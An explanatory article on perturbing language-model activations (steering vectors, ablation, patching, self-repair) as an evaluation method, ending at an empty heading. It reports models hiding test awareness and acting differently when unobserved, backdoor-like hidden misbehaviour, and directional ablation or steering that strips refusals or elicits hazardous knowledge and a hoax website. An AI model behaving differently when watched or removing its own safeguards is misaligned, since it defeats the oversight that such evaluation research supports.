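# Temporarily perturbing the internal states of AI systems as an evaluation method

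## What can be perturbed in a running model, and why evaluators do it

Temporary perturbation is a way to test an AI model while it runs. An evaluator alters some of the numbers the model computes while producing its output, observes how the model's behaviour changes as the alteration grows, and then removes the alteration. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Evaluators usually want to learn how a model might behave in circumstances that a written test does not reproduce. What they can alter, and how long an alteration lasts, depends on how the model generates text.

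### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,600 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest model and 48 in the largest, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the token's residual stream.

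A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and adds up their values, with the most weight on the tokens whose keys match best. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the stream instead of overwriting it. If h is the stream that enters a layer, the stream that leaves it is

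h + (output of attention) + (output of feed-forward).

This makes the model easy to perturb, because anything an evaluator adds to h at one layer becomes part of the input to the later layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule uses these probabilities to pick one token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. The software appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

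### Five kinds of state

The behaviour of a running model therefore depends on five things, and a change to each has its own lifetime.

| State | What it is | How long a change lasts | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | Until someone replaces them; it affects every conversation that this copy serves | Reloading the original file |
| Activations of the current step | The numbers the model computes for one token, residual stream included | One step, unless the evaluator repeats the change at the next | Stopping |
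| KV cache | Stored keys and values of earlier tokens | As long as the software keeps those entries | Recomputing the cache from the text without the perturbation |
| Text so far | Prompt, conversation and the model's own output | As long as the text stays in the model's input | Deleting or editing it |
| Outside environment | Files, accounts and messages that an agent's tools can reach | Indefinitely, whatever happens to the model | Restoring a backup, where one exists |

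A change to the activations is the shortest-lived of these, but its effects can remain in the cache and the text after the perturbation is switched off. If an evaluator adds a vector at a single step and then stops, the weights are unchanged, but the altered keys and values from that step stay in the cache, where they can influence later tokens. The vector may also have changed which token the model chose, and that token is now part of the text. If the model is an agent, the token may belong to a command that deletes a file, and switching off the perturbation does not restore the file.

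*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a study of steering models towards positive or negative feeling, checks whether the text written under steering can shift a model's activations by itself. The experimenters steered each model's activations in one direction or the other while it wrote. They then fed the finished text back through the model without steering and measured whether the activations still leaned the same way. A steering strength passed the check only if they did, by more than chance would explain.

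### The method in four steps

Experiments differ a great deal in detail, but a complete one has four steps:

1. Record a baseline. Run the unperturbed model on the test material, often enough to learn how much its answers vary by chance.
2. Perturb at several doses. Repeat the runs with the alteration at different sizes, and in the opposite direction where that makes sense.
3. Measure behaviour. Score the answers for the property under study, and also for general damage.
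4. Restore and check. Remove the alteration, return the cache, the text and the environment to their earlier condition, and confirm that the baseline behaviour comes back.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) illustrates the first three. The experiment tested whether an injected vector could replace a written mood induction in language models that stand in for human survey respondents. It included a baseline without injection, a comparison with the written induction, an active control and a series of doses. The models' answers to a question that checked for the induced state moved steadily with the dose, both for gratitude and for a feeling of lacking control. At the highest dose, however, the software could read only 72% of the gratitude answers and 77% of the lack-of-control answers, so the scores at that dose describe only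 the readable answers.

Testing a perturbation at a single dose gives one number, which can't show whether a stronger push would produce more of the same effect or the start of a breakdown. Doses of opposite sign add another check, because a real effect should reverse. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) used seven doses, from −1 through zero to +1, along a direction for judging an answer correct or incorrect. When the model answered yes or no, the share of "correct" verdicts rose by 9.3 percentage points from −1 to +1.

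A perturbed model has to be restored by something outside it. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, tools for steering their own activations and for clearing the effects. In early trials, the models often steered themselves so strongly that they fell into repetitive loops and could no longer call the clearing tool. Black and Bloom then added a monitor that cleared the steering when the output first degraded and ended the run if it degraded again.

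### What testing by prompts can miss

Most safety evaluations consist of prompts and answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds this way is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Nobody can search all the inputs, because there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They propose also testing models under changes to their activations or weights, much as engineers require a building to withstand loads several times greater than any it should meet.

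In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. After a treatment designed to remove that knowledge, it scored 0.26, about the same as guessing. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score only to 0.28, so an evaluator using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best of six attacks on the model's internals raised it to 0.66. The most effective of these attacks retrained the weights, so the model may have relearned the knowledge rather than recovered it. Relearning seems less likely, though, because sixteen training steps were enough to undo leading removal methods.

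Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a similar gap for behaviour. They trained five models to misbehave, each in its own way, but only when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) implied that nobody would review the answer. Five control models had no such habit. Ten prompt-based attacks drew out the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both groups. But when they trained a random 5% of each model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, the model with the hidden habit learned it faster than its control in all five pairs. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters, because neither model learned the behaviour, or too many, because both did. This method also changes the model's weights, and is temporary only in that the evaluator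 can discard the altered copy. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Prompts have another weakness, which using more of them may not fix. A model may represent internally that it is being tested, and behave accordingly, without any sign of this in its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's figures for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

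Tools that read activations can help here, within limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool the company's behavioural tests, and describes a tool that translates activations into English. In a long simulated conversation with a dependent, distressed user, the translations described a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model behaved well throughout, but reading its activations cannot show whether that representation was the cause, since the two might merely occur together. To find out, an evaluator has to weaken the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing the model's signs of evaluation awareness sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses.

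Sometimes adding a sentence to the prompt works as well as perturbing a model's internal states. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign whenever it treated a prompt as a test. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation. When prompting has such a large effect, there is little reason to perturb the model. Perturbation is easier to justify when the evaluator does not know which words to try, or suspects that the model's behaviour does not follow from them.

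### How far the comparison with drug studies holds

Researchers in this area often compare these perturbations to drugs, and much of the comparison is sound. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering as "artificial neuromodulation", and the tool in the UK AISI experiment was called "take_drug".

Of the concepts from pharmacology, dose applies most directly to steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies three steering strengths: where the behaviour flips, where steering works best, and where the output collapses. This is much like finding the range between an effective dose and a toxic one. Steering can also have side effects. In the same study, steering Qwen2.5 models towards an emotion at higher strengths made them produce Chinese words for it, whatever the language of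 the prompt.

As in medicine, a placebo helps separate the effect of the treatment, here the vector added to the activations, from the effect of the text describing it. In UK AISI's placebo arm, the models called the tool but their activations didn't change. Qwen3-32B still sometimes wrote as though intoxicated, so the description of the drug was enough to cause this. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) studies the effect of text alone by telling a model in the prompt that it is on a psychoactive substance and measuring what happens to its accuracy.

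In a drug trial, washout is the period in which one treatment leaves the body before the next begins. Models also need a washout, but it works differently because they have no metabolism. A body breaks a drug down gradually, over hours or days. An added vector has its full strength at every step where the software adds it, and none once the software stops. Any effects that outlast the vector remain in the cache, the text or the environment, and the evaluator has to clear them because waiting does not remove them.

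A drug acts wherever the body has a binding site for it, whereas an evaluator chooses the layer and tokens to which a vector is applied. A vector can also carry a particular subject. In the comments on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post on the limits of steering, one reader compared a vector's strength to a drug's dose, and recognising and resisting a vector to a person pushing back against LSD. The post's author objected that no drug makes people believe they have a certain name or bring rabbits into every conversation, and that drugs act more like a change of temperature, affecting the machinery rather than its contents. The commenter largely agreed but kept the analogy for dose and consent. That seems about right, because some vectors resemble a general change of mood or style, but UK AISI's collection of 40 also included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for goblins.

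The greatest difference from clinical trials is that a model can be copied exactly, which helps the evaluator. A person can't be restored to exactly the same state before each dose of a drug, so clinical trials spread doses over groups or over time. An evaluator can save a model's state and start every dose from that point. Once enough repetitions have averaged out the randomness of sampling, any difference between the runs comes from the dose. This precision applies only to the model tested. When UK AISI required two models to take a vector while solving school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed.

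### Where the method came from

The technique began as a way to control text. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) kept the weights of the small GPT-2 fixed and searched for a vector that would make the model write a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make the sentence more probable. The resulting "steering vectors" reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly when added in the middle layers, but largely failed when added just before the output. The paper also includes an early test of a vector at different strengths. A vector for negative sentiment left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged at half and full strength. At one and a half times full strength, the model repeated itself about a bitter taste, and at double strength it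 wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

In 2023, *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, showed how to make a steering vector without searching for one. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference during a new run. The largest GPT-2 then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that brought up the topic from about 2% to more than 90%. They also tested the model's general knowledge and found it intact.

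A proposal in the same year extended activation engineering from controlling models to red-teaming them (attacking them to find their faults). The reasoning was that if a small change to a model's activations brings out a behaviour, some prompt probably could too. The proposal also argued that a model which resists such changes offers stronger assurance than one which has only passed a list of prompts. The test case was Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to decline unsafe questions. With a "refusal" vector subtracted from its activations, the model said that it wanted to take over the world, loved eating cereal, was conscious and felt sadness.

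The cereal example is a reason for caution in interpreting the answer about world domination. The vector came from examples of agreeing and refusing, so removing it may have made the model agree with whatever a question suggested, and the answer need not reveal a hidden goal. Subramani and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, since a vector optimised for the purpose can make a model write almost any sentence. One reader of the proposal raised the converse problem, asking how safe a model is if a push of a given strength fails to break it, and how much effort with prompts that strength corresponds to. The proposal had no scale for answering these questions.

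## Adding a direction to the activations

The usual way to perturb a model's activations is to add a vector to them that was computed in advance from example texts. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the texts, the layer and the multiple of the vector to add.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

Steering begins with two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as flattery, and as little as possible in anything else. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn a written definition of each property into 100 questions and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the property and the other not. The model under study answered every question under every instruction, which gave 500 pairs of answers per property. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026)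 adds a second language model to discard answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour.

Each text then passes through the model while software records the residual stream at one layer. The software can record the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, or average over the tokens of the answer. Robertson and colleagues found that the average produced vectors that steered better. The steering vector v is the difference between two means:

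v = (mean activation on texts with the property) − (mean activation on texts without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the questions they answer. Turner and colleagues found that adding the positive activations alone worked less well. During a new run, the evaluator replaces the activation h at the chosen layer and tokens with

h′ = h + c v,

where the coefficient c sets the strength. A negative c pushes the other way.

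Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. If the texts with the property average (3, 1) and those without it average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). Many researchers rescale the difference to length 1, which here gives (1, 0). With c = 2, the activation (1, 4) becomes

(1, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 4).

The first number rises by 2, and the second stays at 4 because the two sets of texts did not differ in it. The resulting activation may not match any that a real text would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests for this by comparing steered activations with natural ones.

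If the positive and negative texts are badly matched, the vector also picks up differences unrelated to the property. Suppose the positive texts shared a topic that raised the second number, making their average (3, 2). The difference would then be (2, 1), and a push of the same length would move (1, 4) to about (2.8, 4.9), steering the model towards the topic as well as the property. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created this problem by building vectors for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. A vector computed from averages then pointed largely along the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and its steering score fell by 46%. Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which texts about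 the target concept vary more than texts about other concepts do. This limited the fall to 12%.

The number of texts matters less than their quality. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs for 36 behaviours. Most vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for the same behaviour.

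The evaluator can also find the direction v by training a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart and using the probe's weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared such vectors with differences of means for two traits in two models. The directions nearly coincided in three of the four cases, with average similarities of 0.94 to 0.99, and in the fourth the similarity was 0.80.

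### Attaching and removing the hook

Programming libraries such as PyTorch let a user attach a function, called a hook, to any layer of a model. Whenever the layer finishes its computation, the library passes the output to the hook, and whatever the hook returns goes on to the next layer. In simplified form:

```python
def add_vector(layer, inputs, output):
    return output + c * v

handle = model.layers[13].register_forward_hook(add_vector)
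# generate text here
handle.remove()
```

After the last line runs, the model computes as it did before, apart from any traces in the cache or the text. If the evaluator forgets that line, the hook keeps adding the vector in every later run, and attaching the hook twice adds the vector twice. The evaluator can catch both mistakes by running a fixed prompt before and after the experiment and comparing the output probabilities. Hooks require access to the model's internals, which in practice means public weights or the developer's cooperation.

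A hook can act on every token or only on some. Turner and colleagues added the vector from their single pair of prompts at one token position. Contrastive activation addition, a common later version, averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. The best coefficient depends heavily on this choice. In a search over settings for Llama 3 8B, *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024) found a best coefficient of 20 for a single injection during the reading of the prompt and 1 for injection at every step, though the latter was at a slightly earlier layer.

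### Variants of the method

Sparse autoencoders remove the need for contrasting texts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Automated tools label the features by the kinds of text that activate them. An evaluator can add a feature's direction like any other vector, or clamp the feature, which means holding it at a set value regardless of its original value. In the two-number example, clamping the first number at 3 turns both (1, 4) and (2.5, 4) into (3, 4). Adding 2 to the first number instead turns them into (3, 4) and (4.5, 4).

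The labels can mislead, because a feature that responds to a topic in the input does not necessarily make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that most features do only one of these, and that choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features more similar to their nearest neighbour in the dictionary tended to be less steerable, with a correlation of −0.49 in the setting where the relation was strongest.

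Rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) give two reasons for preferring it to addition. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another. Current models also rescale activations before each attention and feed-forward part, which makes direction matter more than length. In the example, addition turned (1, 4) into (3, 4), increasing the length from about 4.1 to 5. Rotating (1, 4) by about 23 degrees instead gives roughly (2.5, 3.3), which has the same direction as (3, 4) but the original length.

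When steering rotates the activations, its strength is set as an angle. Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website that would cause panic. Steered to 20 degrees, the model refused. At 100 degrees it offered to describe a fictional example, at 200 it started designing one, and at 300 it called the idea unethical and proposed a responsible website instead. However, rotation did poorly when Xenos and colleagues compared methods for steering emotions and counted only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 18.1 out of 100, barely above the unsteered model's 16.5, while a plain difference of means scored 58.6. Xenos and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gap is large, and it recurred on the two other models.

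Function vectors, introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), represent a task instead of a trait. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes a simple version, in which the experimenter averages the final token's activations over prompts that demonstrate a task by example, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms. Adding this average while the model reads a new word steers it towards producing the antonym, with no examples in the prompt. The original version extracts the vector from attention heads that tests have shown to matter for the task, according to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024). *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) instead subtracts the average over prompts without demonstrations from the average over prompts with them, so its function vector is another difference of means.

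An evaluator can also edit the KV cache once and leave the later computation alone. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, computed separate difference vectors for keys and values, S<sub>K</sub> and S<sub>V</sub>, from prompts with and without worked reasoning. After the model had read a new prompt, they changed the stored entries for one token at every layer:

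K′ = K + c<sub>K</sub> S<sub>K</sub> and V′ = V + c<sub>V</sub> S<sub>V</sub>.

The effect of ordinary steering can build up, because each new token is steered directly and also attends to tokens that were already steered. The cache edit is made once and affects later tokens only through attention. On a set of science questions, the cache edit raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On school mathematics, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. A drawback for temporary perturbations is that the evaluator can't undo the edit by removing a hook and must restore the original cache entries instead.

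### Which behaviours steering can change

The same method works well for some behaviours and badly for others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested it on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 scoring the answers from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower than prompting for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and types of person such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

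That pattern suits safety evaluators, who mostly care about dispositions, but steering has serious side effects. Across all trials, the average score for staying on the question was 44.0 under steering and at least 78.6 under prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Most traits peaked at a moderate steering coefficient.

Steering can work on average but fail on individual questions. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on two-choice questions about 36 behaviours, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week. Steering moved the average in the intended direction, but made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

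Braun found that an evaluator can partly predict this before steering by checking whether the contrast pairs agree. Each pair gives a difference, and v is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which is close to both. If they give (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead, the individual differences are just as long, but they mostly cancel, and the average (1, 0) is close to neither. Across the 36 behaviours, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer questions the wrong way when the individual differences agreed more closely with v. The individual differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

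Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the model.

Bas and Novak tried a different predictor, the size of the gap between positive and negative activations, and found no relation to success (a correlation of −0.045). Braun found a relation after dividing the gap by the spread of the activations around each mean. The two results are compatible, since positive and negative activations can overlap despite a wide gap if they are also widely scattered. The studies also measured success differently, one by judging open-ended answers and the other by the probabilities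 of two options.

Robertson and colleagues are more optimistic about single directions. They argue that many reported failures come from using one layer and one coefficient for every behaviour, as Bas and Novak did with layer 15. In their experiments on 20 concepts and three models, steering was most likely to work well at the layers where contrast pairs agreed most. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the average number of trials needed to get close to the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. This shortcut noticeably harmed steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

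They also separated two kinds of disagreement. In the first, different instructions imply different directions for the same question, which better instructions or filtering can reduce. In the second, the instructions agree on each question, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so no single vector suits them all. Concepts that showed more of the second kind tended to have lower best steering scores, with a correlation of −0.46. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so agreement between pairs can guide the choice of vector and layer, but the vector still needs to be tested on new prompts.

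Researchers can also check whether vectors built from different material point in similar directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors from four kinds of cue in the prompt. Three of the four were similar in Gemma-3 12B, the only model whose behaviour the steering changed. In the smaller models, the vectors did not align consistently.

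### Steering compared with prompting

*AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), was the largest early comparison, and it found that prompting worked better than adding a direction. It tested 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The average scores over two layers in each model were 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for difference-of-means directions and 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder features.

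Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as differences of means did, but scored only 0.098 as steering vectors. The best steering method was ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, which scored 0.543. It trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

Later methods narrowed the gap by training the vector on the result it should produce. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains a vector to make answers with the concept more likely when added and less likely when reversed. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does to the activations. They found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each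 token from its own activation:

h′ = h + c s(h) v,

where s(h) is a small trained function that returns zero or a positive number. They trained s and v at every layer to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison at layer 20 shows how far the scores have moved:

| Method | Source of the direction | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.731 | 1.075 |
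| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | Averages over contrasting texts | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training for detection and steering | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | Training on preferred answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | Training to imitate prompts | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last method beat prompting on both models, though its answers on the smaller one were noticeably less relevant to the question. It did worse than prompting on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.3% of them when steered this way and 85.7% when the prompt stated them. The method's success is also of limited use to an evaluator, because a perturbation trained to imitate prompts is unlikely to reveal much that the prompts themselves would miss.

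Steering also does better on tests other than *AXBENCH*. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises *AXBENCH*'s narrow concepts as too fine-grained and poorly organised, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that *AXBENCH* checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction-following. When Xenos and colleagues applied their cleaned-up vectors to *AXBENCH* concepts, prompting still scored higher, 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of truthfulness, the same model scored 80.3 with steering and 58.7 with prompting. Steering also led on personality in all three models, though by only half a point in Qwen3-8B. The comparison somewhat favoured steering, because Xenos and colleagues tuned it separately for each concept but used a short standard instruction as the prompt.

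## Removing components and adding noise

Steering adds something to a model's activations. An evaluator can also remove part of the model's computation, which is called ablation, or randomly damage some of its weights, and see which behaviour suffers. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular part of the model, but the result also depends on what replaces that part and how the rest of the model responds.

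### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The part under test is often an attention head. The attention in each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Later layers need some numbers from the head, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for its output:

- Zero ablation uses zeros. It shows what happens when the head adds nothing at all, not even the constant part of its output that is the same for every prompt.
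- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts. This keeps the constant part, so it tests whether the behaviour needs what the head computes from this particular prompt.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, picked at random. It asks much the same question as mean ablation, but with a value that the head has really produced. It also brings in information from the wrong prompt, so experimenters average over several draws.

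Setting a component's output to zero may put it far outside the values it normally takes. Suppose a component outputs 3 when a statement is true and 1 when the matching statement is false. A neutral value would be 2, halfway between them. Zeroing the component on a true statement instead pushes the model past "false", into a state that neither statement produces.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. If m is the midpoint between the two values and d is half the difference between them (the current statement's value minus the other's), then replacing the output with v gives a dose of

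λ = (v − m) / d.

The unperturbed model has a dose of +1, and a full swap to the opposite statement has a dose of −1. In the example, m is 2 and d is 1, so zero ablation has a dose of −2, and mean ablation has a dose of 0 if the average is 2. If the two outputs had been 3 and 2.5, zero ablation would have had a dose of −11. The dose of a resample ablation depends on the draw, and a draw of 3 changes nothing. With all three methods, the dose depends on the data and can differ from one prompt to the next.

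### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes a single direction from the activation and leaves the rest alone. For a direction r of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·r) r,

where the dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. In the two-number example, steering turned (1, 4) into (3, 4) by adding 2 × (1, 0). Ablating the direction (1, 0) from the steered activation gives

(3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

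This is not the original (1, 4), so ablation does not undo steering. It removes the 2 that steering added and also the 1 that was there before. Subtracting the added vector does restore the original:

(3, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4).

Directional ablation along the first axis turns (1, 4), (3, 4) and (7, 4) all into (0, 4), so experimenters cannot recover the original activation from the ablated one. Later layers can add the same direction back, so experimenters often repeat the ablation at every layer. Directional ablation can also disable a model's safeguards, such as its refusal of harmful requests.

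### Copying activations from another run

In activation patching, the experimenter records activations in one run and copies some of them into another. Resample ablation is a simple case in which the two runs use unrelated prompts. Patching is more informative when the runs differ in only one respect, because it can then show which components carry information about that difference.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a text with ten labelled tokens and either added a concept vector at one token or changed nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The researchers then used patching, copying the outputs of attention heads from one run into another. To test whether the outputs of 32 heads are enough to produce a report, they copied them from an altered run into an unaltered one, and the model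 named a position more often. To test whether the report depends on a separately chosen set of 32 heads, they copied those heads' outputs from an unaltered run into an altered one, which made "none" more common.

The model computed the copied values itself, so patching avoids the problem with zeros, although the values may still fit badly with the rest of the run. Researchers can also check a steering method by patching in the activation that steering is supposed to reach.

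### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because other parts of the model may make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They measured a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the token the model is about to choose. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and the change carries through all later layers.

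On 1,209 prompts about facts, ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation should do at least as much because it may also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

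In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing the head sometimes raised the score.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the output, without any change in other components. Suppose this step rescales every activation to length 1. It turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). If ablation first removes the 3, the step turns (0, 4) into (0, 1), so the second number is 1 instead of 0.8. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of a small model, where only the rescaling could compensate for the head's removal. Zeroing the head sometimes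 raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been adding to that score.

Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for self-repair unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed one: much of what looks like repair is the end of an opposition that was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to those for the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later components contributed at each step. For 68 of the components, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the dose:

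E(λ) = a + γλ.

The slope γ was negative for 52 of the components. Such a component counteracts the main neurons in the undamaged model, and does so less as their signal weakens. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal was reduced and then reversed. A backup that switched on only after damage would bend the line. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses that were not used to fit them.

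Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment, which altered single neurons in one true-or-false task. The earlier 30% came from removing whole heads on general text, so the two results need not conflict.

The amount of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The experimenters ablated heads that retrieve the right name, and compared the models where the heads' lost contribution was 0.5. The smallest model made up slightly more than the whole loss, whereas a loss of 0.38 remained in the largest.

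Much of this difference fits the idea of a standing opposition. Some heads normally suppress the name that the model is about to produce. When they suppressed it less, this offset about 73% of the loss in the smallest model but little more than 10% in the largest, where the suppression had been weaker to begin with. The largest model also had other protective responses. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads from responding, the damage grew by about 0.30. The trend comes from one kind of sentence, so it may not hold for other behaviours. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a large model will tolerate an ablation because a small one did.

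If an ablation has no effect, a useful check is to repeat it while holding later components at their original values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backup heads by identifying which heads matter more once the main ones are removed. The experimenters tested each candidate by freezing it so that it could not respond, then measuring how much further the behaviour declined. The two measures were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases.

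### Noise as a lesion of adjustable size

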